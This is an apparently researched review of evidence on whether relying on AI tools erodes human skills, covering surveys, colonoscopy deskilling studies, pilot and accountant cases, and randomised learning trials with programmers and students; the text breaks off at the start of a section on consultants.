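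Gerlich says the questionnaire included items from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test. The full test has 50 items, 25 of which require people to construct their own answers. Gerlich's questionnaire had 23 questions, including those on age and education, and people answered most of them on a six-point scale of frequency or agreement. Such answers mainly record how people see themselves, and Gerlich lists reliance on self-report as a limitation.

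The reported results are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The two measures would therefore share either 24 per cent or 46 per cent of their variation, calculated by squaring the correlation. The −0.49 may refer to a single question about evaluating sources, because the text gives −0.494 for that question, but the table labels it only "critical thinking".

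Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), published that September, replaced a table that the journal had printed twice under different titles, and said the conclusions were unaffected. In the corrected article, the analyses of critical thinking and "deep thinking activities" have the same figures for education and gender, apart from rounding. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one table is probably still wrong. Gerlich also describes the critical-thinking table as evidence that AI use has an effect, but its rows cover only education, gender, occupation and age.

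The claim about offloading comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Gerlich estimates a total link of −0.42 between AI use and critical thinking, of which −0.25 runs through offloading and −0.17 does not, so offloading would account for about 60 per cent of the link. But Gerlich collected all the data at one time, and the same figures could arise if people who already found critical thinking hard offloaded more of it and so used AI more. One table also gives a correlation of 0.89 between AI use and offloading, so the questions about each may have measured nearly the same thing.

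Younger participants used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking. However, they may have had less education and experience for reasons unrelated to AI, and more educated participants scored higher. In the interviews, several people said they felt they were losing the ability to think critically. One middle-aged participant used AI for almost everything and wondered whether they still thought things through as thoroughly as before. This is useful evidence of how people experience the tools, but nobody had tested whether this participant's thinking had declined.

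*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that Gerlich's evidence doesn't establish a decline in skill. It also describes a survey of Chinese university students in which those who felt more dependent on AI reported weaker critical thinking and more mental fatigue. The link was weaker among students with better information literacy. The similar pattern makes it less likely that Gerlich's result was a fluke of one sample. But this survey also questioned people only once, so it is just as hard to tell whether the reliance on AI or the weaker critical thinking came first.

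### Worry about losing skills

According to People Matters, a human-resources publication, IBM surveyed 8,800 full-time employees worldwide for a 2026 study, and 60 per cent were concerned that AI was weakening their skills. Of those, 75 per cent (about 45 per cent of all respondents) said the erosion had already begun, most often in critical thinking.

An employee who tells IBM that her critical thinking has eroded might mean that she does it less often, that she does it worse, or that it feels harder now that she is used to having help. IBM defines skills erosion as occurring when employees stop practising existing skills because AI does the work, which makes these meanings difficult to separate. An analyst who has stopped building market models, for example, may still be able to build one well.

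People may also be poor judges of their own loss of skill, as they are of their own situation awareness, and could overestimate or underestimate it. A worker may feel rusty after a month with an AI tool but recover within an hour, or she may feel as capable as ever because the reports she produces with the tool keep getting better.

IBM also surveyed 1,500 human-resources chiefs and other senior workforce executives. Four in five thought AI created "invisible work" such as validating output and correcting errors, which fits the shift towards verification that Lee and colleagues found. Forty-one per cent thought employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI recommendations, a barrier that Lee and colleagues did not list. An analyst could spot the wrong market size but keep quiet because her manager trusts the tool, and it would look as though she had missed the error.

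Managers' opinions of their staff are even less direct evidence of skill than workers' opinions of themselves. Almost 90 per cent of the leaders surveyed for BCG's *When Everyone Uses AI Companies Risk Critical Skills* (2026) cited unchallenged reliance on AI output as a factor in declining capability. These leaders may have seen staff accept poor drafts, but haste could explain that as easily as lost skill.

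Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Physicians can have this worry without having lost any skill, or even before they use AI much. The article also describes research that measured performance directly, including a fall in how often Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths when they worked without their AI tool. This research is much stronger evidence of skill loss than the survey, but the endoscopists' tool analyses images and is not generative AI.

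The workers who worry most about losing their skills may not be the ones most at risk. The airline pilots who switched off their autopilots to stay proficient were presumably worried about their skills. If worried nurses and physicians also practice without AI, they may lose less skill than colleagues who have never thought about it. To find out, researchers would have to test both groups without AI and compare the results with how they performed before they had it.

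## How experienced workers perform when the tool is taken away

The direct way to look for skill atrophy is to test experienced workers before they get a tool, let them use it for some months, and then test them again without it. It also helps to have a second group who kept working by hand, since a year brings other changes besides the tool. The effect of the tool is then

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

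where T₀ and T₁ are the tool users' average unaided scores before and after the period of use, and C₀ and C₁ are the other group's scores at the same times. Suppose all of a firm's analysts average 80 out of 100 on a test of model building. A year later, those with an AI tool average 70 without it and those who never had it average 76. Perhaps the second test was harder. Either way, the tool accounts for six of the ten points.

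Even those six points may not reflect lost skill. An analyst may only need to warm up, or she may put less effort into work she now expects the tool to do.

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested how experienced knowledge workers perform without generative AI after months of using it. The nearest evidence comes from studies of pilots, accountants, doctors and customer-support agents, each of which lacks some element of that test.

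### Forgetting through disuse

Later research supports Bainbridge's claim that skills deteriorate when people don't use them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned something and then stopped practising. The loss grew from about zero right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person after that long does worse than about 92 per cent of people who have just finished training.

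People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed. The heat pump analyst's work is nearly all cognitive and has to be accurate, so both findings suggest that the analyst is at greater risk.

Her loss is probably smaller than 1.4 standard deviations, though. She reconciled sales figures for years before the tool arrived, whereas someone who has just finished a course has had little time to consolidate what they learned. She also still reads a report on the subject every quarter. The estimate for long gaps may be unreliable too. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short intervals.

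Like knowledge workers who use generative AI, airline pilots keep working while automation does much of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Inside Science, pilots followed the computer's instructions by hand when the autopilot was off, and had to work out from the instruments where to steer when the flight director was off. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

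*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as following the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner called these tasks "flat-out intellectual work" and said the worrying problems appeared there.

Bainbridge expected disuse to damage an operator's feel for the controls in particular, and the pilots did better on that than her argument suggests. The result fits her account of the operator's current picture of the process rather well. But an operator who walks into the control room lacks that picture because he hasn't been watching, while the pilots seem to have had difficulty building one at all, which a few more minutes wouldn't necessarily fix.

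However, Casner and colleagues compared levels of automation. They didn't test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, and because navigating without a map is hard, some of these pilots may never have been good at it. The researchers also suggested that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation is on. An analyst who follows how her tool estimated a market's size may therefore keep more of her skill than one who reads only the total, though the experiment didn't test analysts or any task like market modeling.

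### Accountants who lost their software

The closest case to office work comes from fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a company owns and uses for years, such as vans and machines. Suppose a client buys a machine for €12,000 and writes it off evenly over six years, at €2,000 a year. After four years, its book value is €4,000. If the client then sells it for €5,000, the accountant must record a gain of €1,000 and remove the machine from the register. Software can do this for thousands of items, and an accountant who never does it herself may forget the steps.

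*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants seem to have lost skills after their work was automated. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm removed its fixed-asset software during a major organisational change, and the accountants couldn't complete the work without it, which caused serious problems for clients. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same case, though it calls the company an IT service firm. In that account, the automation seemed effective, and the loss of skill stayed hidden until managers discontinued the system.

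The 2023 paper attributes the skill loss to complacency, both in individual accountants and in the organisation. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to whether its output was right and to maintaining their own competence. Checking less therefore comes before skill loss and helps cause it. The loss could then reinforce itself, because an accountant who has lost skill has less reason to check and so gets even less practice.

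Workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill while the software is running. This is a problem for employers because, as *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* points out, workers can remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough.

Evidence from one firm can show that skilled office workers may become unable to do work they are still responsible for, but not how often that happens. The organisational change also makes the cause harder to identify. If experienced people left or changed jobs at the same time, some of those who struggled may never have learned the task, which is different from losing a skill. Accountants who remembered everything could also have struggled if the replacement for the software was badly planned.

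Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and said complacency had surprised his team. He may be right about the software. If it saved the firm thousands of hours over the years, a few bad months could have been worth it for the firm, though not for its clients. The software also wasn't generative AI. An accountant who has ChatGPT draft an explanation of her asset register still sees more of the work than one whose system posts the entries without showing them to her.

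### The Polish colonoscopy study

Unlike the accountants, endoscopists have a recorded score from before their software was introduced. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

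Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021. The AI, which was not generative, marked possible polyps on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the AI in place, while the doctors got used to it.

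| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The real fall could be barely noticeable or more than a third of the original rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

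The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45 per cent of them were men, up from 38 per cent. The larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. Younger people have fewer, but the age difference can't explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced.

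It is harder to rule out a change in why patients were examined. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with less to find. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of all patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were hurrying.

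The AI-assisted examinations make this worry more serious. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the patients had been comparable and the doctors as good as before, detection with AI should have been well above the earlier rate of 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So either the doctors did worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing assisted detection with the unaided detection of doctors whose performance AI had already lowered.

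The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the fall. Rates also fell further at centres where they were higher at the start, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. Doctors who have an unusually good autumn will tend to look worse in winter even if nothing has changed. That could explain why the best performers' rates fell most, but it would explain the fall in the average only if autumn was unusually good across the four centres.

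### Lost ability or lost attention

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, it isn't clear that the doctors lost any skill. They did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the second period, so they got plenty of unaided practice. Someone who has done a job for 27 years is unlikely to forget how in three months while still doing it unaided about half the time.

Budzyń and colleagues themselves assume a different mechanism, in which people come to over-rely on such systems and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without them. This is closer to automation complacency than to skill atrophy, although here the complacency persists when the automation is gone. A doctor who is used to seeing a marker around each polyp may search less thoroughly without one, even if she still has the skill to find the polyps.

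Their defence of the study supports this reading. They answer the objection that the doctors' abilities might have changed for other reasons by saying that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change significantly over a short period. If that's true, it counts equally against the idea that AI changed those skills.

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Levartovsky and Kopylov thought that endoscopists might be "looking for AI markings and not for polyps", citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they used AI. They also noted that AI may not help with serrated polyps, a flatter kind that can also become cancerous. The Polish detection rate excluded most of these. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the fall might have been larger if serrated polyps had been included, because these polyps take more mental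 effort to spot.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may be reallocating skill rather than simply losing it. When a tool reliably finds polyps, a doctor may spend less effort watching each frame and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This is possible, but a doctor who exposes more of the lining should also find more adenomas, which is hard to reconcile with a falling detection rate.

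In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. They also cited aviation research in which heavy automation reduced pilots' manual skill. Casner and colleagues' results for hand-flying were more reassuring.

### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Norwegian clinics in which each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue. Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

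Six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after the researchers took it away. From the first period to the last, the rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three, and the trial found no significant loss of skill. It also included seven less experienced doctors, who did better with the tool and showed no significant change after it was removed.

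Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because they measured performance after the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between examinations with and without it. An effect on attention might fade once the tool is gone, since a doctor who knows that no marker will appear for the next hundred patients may soon go back to searching properly. Lost knowledge would probably not return as easily.

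But the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Some doctors in the trial disliked its sound signal. If they didn't rely on it, they had no reason to get worse when it was taken away. The result is also imprecise. The confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp, which would take the rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one.

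A longer study in Japan found no decline either. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 endoscopists at one centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 examined without it. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

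Three years is long enough for slow forgetting to show, but doctors could also improve for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss caused by the tool. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI would separate the two effects. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the study robust evidence but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because all the Polish doctors were experienced.

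A steady detection rate might also hide a change in what doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and only 16 with it. They suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small, and that a tool designed to reveal small, subtle growths would make little difference to finding cancers that averaged about 2 centimetres across. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. This explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the matched groups less trustworthy for other comparisons.

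These studies measured how well doctors find polyps when the AI is off. None tested whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes, and a doctor who searches carelessly without the AI might still recognise a false marker at once when it is on.

### Customer-support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the one large study that measured unaided work after the use of generative AI, found evidence against skill loss. It covered 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that recommended responses while they dealt with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average.

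When technical faults took the AI assistant offline, the agents were still more productive than they had been before getting it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as evidence that the agents had learned something lasting from its recommendations.

Outages make a good test in some ways. Neither the agents nor their managers chose the timing, so nobody could prepare, and the agents were handling real customers. But productivity can rise over time for reasons unrelated to AI, so the comparison with agents who didn't yet have the assistant matters. Outages are also short, and an agent who has seen the AI's answer to a billing question forty times in the past month can probably repeat it during one, even if she couldn't work out the answer to a question she had never seen.

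The outage result is an average across agents, so it doesn't rule out a loss among the experienced ones. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most from the AI. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster with it, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Suppose 70 new agents are 20 per cent more productive during an outage than before they had the AI, and 30 veterans are 10 per cent less productive. If they all started at the same level, the group is 11 per cent more productive on average, even though the veterans got worse. These figures are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the experienced agents did get worse.

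The results for the support agents and the Polish doctors may differ mostly because the agents had more to learn from their tool. A new agent can learn a lot from an assistant that passes on good answers, but a doctor with 27 years' experience has little to learn from a marker on a screen, so any effect on her unaided work is more likely to be bad. Trials with learners are a better test than outages of whether new workers learn from an assistant.

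How well people work without the tool probably also depends on what it showed them. The support agents could read each recommendation, use it with a customer and find out whether it solved the problem. Bainbridge thought people acquired knowledge in much this way. A polyp marker shows a doctor where to look during that examination, but she doesn't learn how to search from it. The accountants' software seems to have done most of the job without them.

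The same AI tool could leave the heat pump analyst in either position. If it explains why it left out wholesalers' sales, she may remember the reason when the tool is down. If it gives her only the finished market size, she gets neither the practice nor the explanation. If she has known about double counting for fifteen years, she learns nothing new from the explanation, though reading it every quarter might keep her from forgetting.

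## Randomised trials of learning with AI help

An analyst who joins the heat pump team this year may never build the report by hand. That puts her in the later generation that Bainbridge wrote about. Researchers study whether people like her learn the skill at all by giving AI help to some learners at random and then testing everyone without it.

These trials can show whether people learn a skill while a tool does some of the work, but not whether an experienced analyst loses a skill she already has.

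### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial that comes close to office work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for doing several jobs at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

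All participants had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and said that a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions about the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code did and what was wrong with faulty code. Nobody was allowed to use AI during the quiz.

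According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. These averages may not be exact, because they differ by 17 percentage points, while the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 per cent of the marks. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which puts the average AI user below about 77 per cent of those who worked without AI. Each group had only 26 people, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 27 percentage points.

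The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant, which used up much of the time it might have saved. Everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the questions about faulty code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI got better at diagnosing errors because they made more of them, a median of three compared with one. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, a warning appears when a programmer leaves out the keyword that makes a program wait for a job's result. To fix it, the programmer has to understand how Trio handles jobs, which the quiz also covered.

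This result is relevant to whether people who lack a skill miss more errors. A debugging question is like giving the analyst her draft again and telling her that one figure is wrong. Someone who can't find an error after being told it exists is unlikely to notice it in ordinary work. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to analyse the question types separately, and the quiz didn't test whether participants would catch an AI assistant's mistake while working.

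### How the programmers used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
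| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. This doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, because participants chose how to use it, and those who asked why the code worked may have been keener or better programmers. The keener half of the group without AI probably scored above 67 per cent. They would be the right comparison, but there is no way to identify them from the trial.

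People who pasted the AI's code scored about the same as people who typed it out by hand, so typing it out seems to teach little.

The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks. Programmers normally learn a library over weeks of use, and someone who lets the AI write everything at first may run into the instructive errors later. The participants also did not need to know Trio for their jobs. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The result is therefore about experienced people picking up a new tool, and it may not apply to a graduate learning a whole profession.

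Anthropic also sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is less likely to have produced the finding that such assistants impede learning, although the company's article recommends the "learning modes" that it and OpenAI offer. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more harm than the chat assistant, because people who use agents don't even have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they tested only the chat assistant.

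### School students with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

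The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. The rest had a guided tutor based on the same model. Teachers had given the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but never the full solution.

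During practice, students without AI averaged 28 marks out of 100. The open chatbot raised this by 48 per cent, to about 42, and the guided tutor by 127 per cent, to about 65. On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32 marks. Those who had used the open chatbot averaged about 27, or 17 per cent lower, and those who had used the guided tutor averaged about 32.

Both this trial and the programmers' trial report a loss of 17 per cent, but on different scales. The students lost 17 per cent of a low average score, or about five marks in 100, with a confidence interval of about one to ten marks. The programmers' gap was 17 marks in 100, a quarter of what the group without AI scored.

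One possible cause was that the open chatbot taught the students wrong methods. When Bastani and colleagues asked it each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. If its errors had misled the students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. The researchers found no such effect for errors in reasoning, and only weak evidence of one for arithmetic errors.

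The researchers concluded that most students were copying the chatbot's answers. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, even though the students knew arithmetic fairly well and should have found those errors easier to catch. These students relied too much on the chatbot, and at least some of them could probably have spotted its mistakes if they had checked.

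The students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. The programmers judged their learning more accurately, since those without AI reported learning more. Some of the programmers who used AI said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

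### What school mathematics can show about employees

The incentives in the Turkish trial resembled those in an office. Practice marks counted towards the students' final grades, so students benefited immediately from copying a right answer. A junior analyst whose manager judges her by her finished reports has the same reason to accept the tool's estimate of a market's size without working it out herself.

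The exam is less like office work. It came straight after practice and repeated the same kinds of problem, so it measured what students had learned in the previous hour. A junior analyst has months to learn, and a client or colleague may correct her during that time. She may also never need to calculate a market size without the tool, but she does need to know when its answer is wrong. The exam tested students on solving problems, not on checking solutions.

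The guided tutor may be hard to reproduce at work. It could give reliable hints because teachers had already solved every problem and written down the likely mistakes. At the analyst's firm, nobody knows the correct size of this quarter's heat pump market until the report is done. A firm could build such a tutor from old reports whose figures it has since verified, but juniors would then be doing exercises instead of client work.

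Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, which would probably raise practice marks. But if exam marks were lower mainly because students copied answers, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't prevent that. Students might copy from it even more readily.

### Brain recordings during essay writing

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays. As Jolakoski and colleagues describe the study, 54 adults wrote in three 20-minute sessions over four months, and the ChatGPT users were worse at quoting from their own essays immediately afterwards. They also showed lower connectivity, a measure of how far activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Eighteen people returned for a further session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former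 ChatGPT users still seemed less engaged, and Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the study's small sample, given its many comparisons, and its analysis of the recordings. It also points out that the study gives opposite directions for the same result about quoting in two places. The session most relevant to lasting effects had the fewest participants. In that session, the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times.

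Even a flawless version of the brain-recording study would provide little evidence about skill. People probably don't have to think as hard when software writes part of an essay, and a recording made while they write can't show how well they will write a year later. Jolakoski and colleagues likewise say that the findings don't establish a permanent change in the brain.

### Whether people generally do worse without the tool

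*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of these experiments. In one of them, a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's performance while they had it and lowered it afterwards. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the opposite result. Students with access to AI during a study session scored higher on a later test without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but with rule-breakers excluded, the advantage was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. For comparison, students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations from the session itself.

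The table compares each group's unaided performance with that of people who learned without AI. For the Turkish students, the figures are the difference in exam marks divided by the spread of marks in the group without AI.

| Trial | Participants | Difference in unaided performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | −0.74 |
| Trials described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* | 1,222 | about −0.42 |
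| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | nearly 1,000 in the whole trial | about −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | as above | about 0 |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | 211 | +0.27 |

In another experiment, with 117 people, using ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. So good work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned, but using AI doesn't always make people learn less.

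Much of the variation seems to depend on what people ask AI to do. In the trial where AI helped, the gains were mostly among students who had it explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had AI. This fits the programmers' results but has the same weakness, because the students chose what to ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but those who struggled may have been more likely to ask.

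The Turkish trial is stronger on this point because the researchers, not the students, decided who got answers and who got hints. But unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Either difference could have prevented the loss, though the evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

AI can teach well when it helps by explaining. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for those who got no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

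Most of these trials tested people within an hour or a week. The only longer-term evidence is observational. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention. Other things changed for students over those ten years, but AI is a likely cause because study time fell on those problems in particular.

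### Junior staff and freelancers

Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who lost their software, expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers. He told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding without hands-on experience, and that the same goes for accounting and law. This prediction holds only if juniors learned a lot from routine work, they learn less when AI does it, and employers don't find another way to teach them.

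The trials support the second assumption for juniors who simply ask for the finished work, but they don't test the other two. The heat pump analyst learned about double counting by matching columns of figures, but she may also have spent many hours on formatting that taught her nothing. The new customer-support agents whose performance held up when their AI assistant was offline seem to have learned from doing routine work with its help. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that feedback from customers helped them, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice, but it adds that neither study tested this explanation.

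Freelancers may face the problem sooner, because they learn mostly through paid work and have no employer to train them. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that clients now have AI do the routine writing or coding and pay freelancers less to correct it than they used to pay for original work. A writer who spends her week correcting AI's mistakes isn't practising writing. She also earns less, so she has less time to learn anything new, and better AI may eventually take over the correcting too. Rajpal compares this to translation, where many translators had already moved from translating to correcting machine drafts for less pay.

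Rajpal's own evidence that freelancers' work has changed comes from an unfinished interview study. The studies he cites are stronger evidence, but they measure demand and pay. Demand for freelancers fell after ChatGPT arrived, most sharply in coding, writing and image generation, and freelancers in the more exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings. Top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. None of this evidence shows that anyone became a worse writer or programmer, though people with fewer contracts get less practice.

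Employers may also find it hard to see which juniors are learning. In the Turkish trial, both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not in the exam. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studies 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. A style of practice that the paper associates with AI went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI screen out people who use it in place of practice, leaving those who use it alongside practice. Alternatively, stronger programmers may use AI differently. Either way, a manager who reads only AI-assisted drafts has difficulty telling who is learning. Two juniors may give her equally good reports on the heat pump market even though only one of them knows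 why the tool left out the wholesalers.

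## Whether people catch errors in generative AI output

Researchers have tested whether consultants, doctors and recruiters catch AI errors by giving them AI help on problems where the AI is wrong and counting how often they go wrong too. A manager who wants to know which of two juniors understands the heat pump market could do something similar by giving both a draft with a known error in it.

### Consultants and a problem that GPT-4 got wrong

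In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked either with GPT-4 or without AI. On 18 realistic tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks on average, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that was more than 40 per cent higher in quality than that of consultants without AI.

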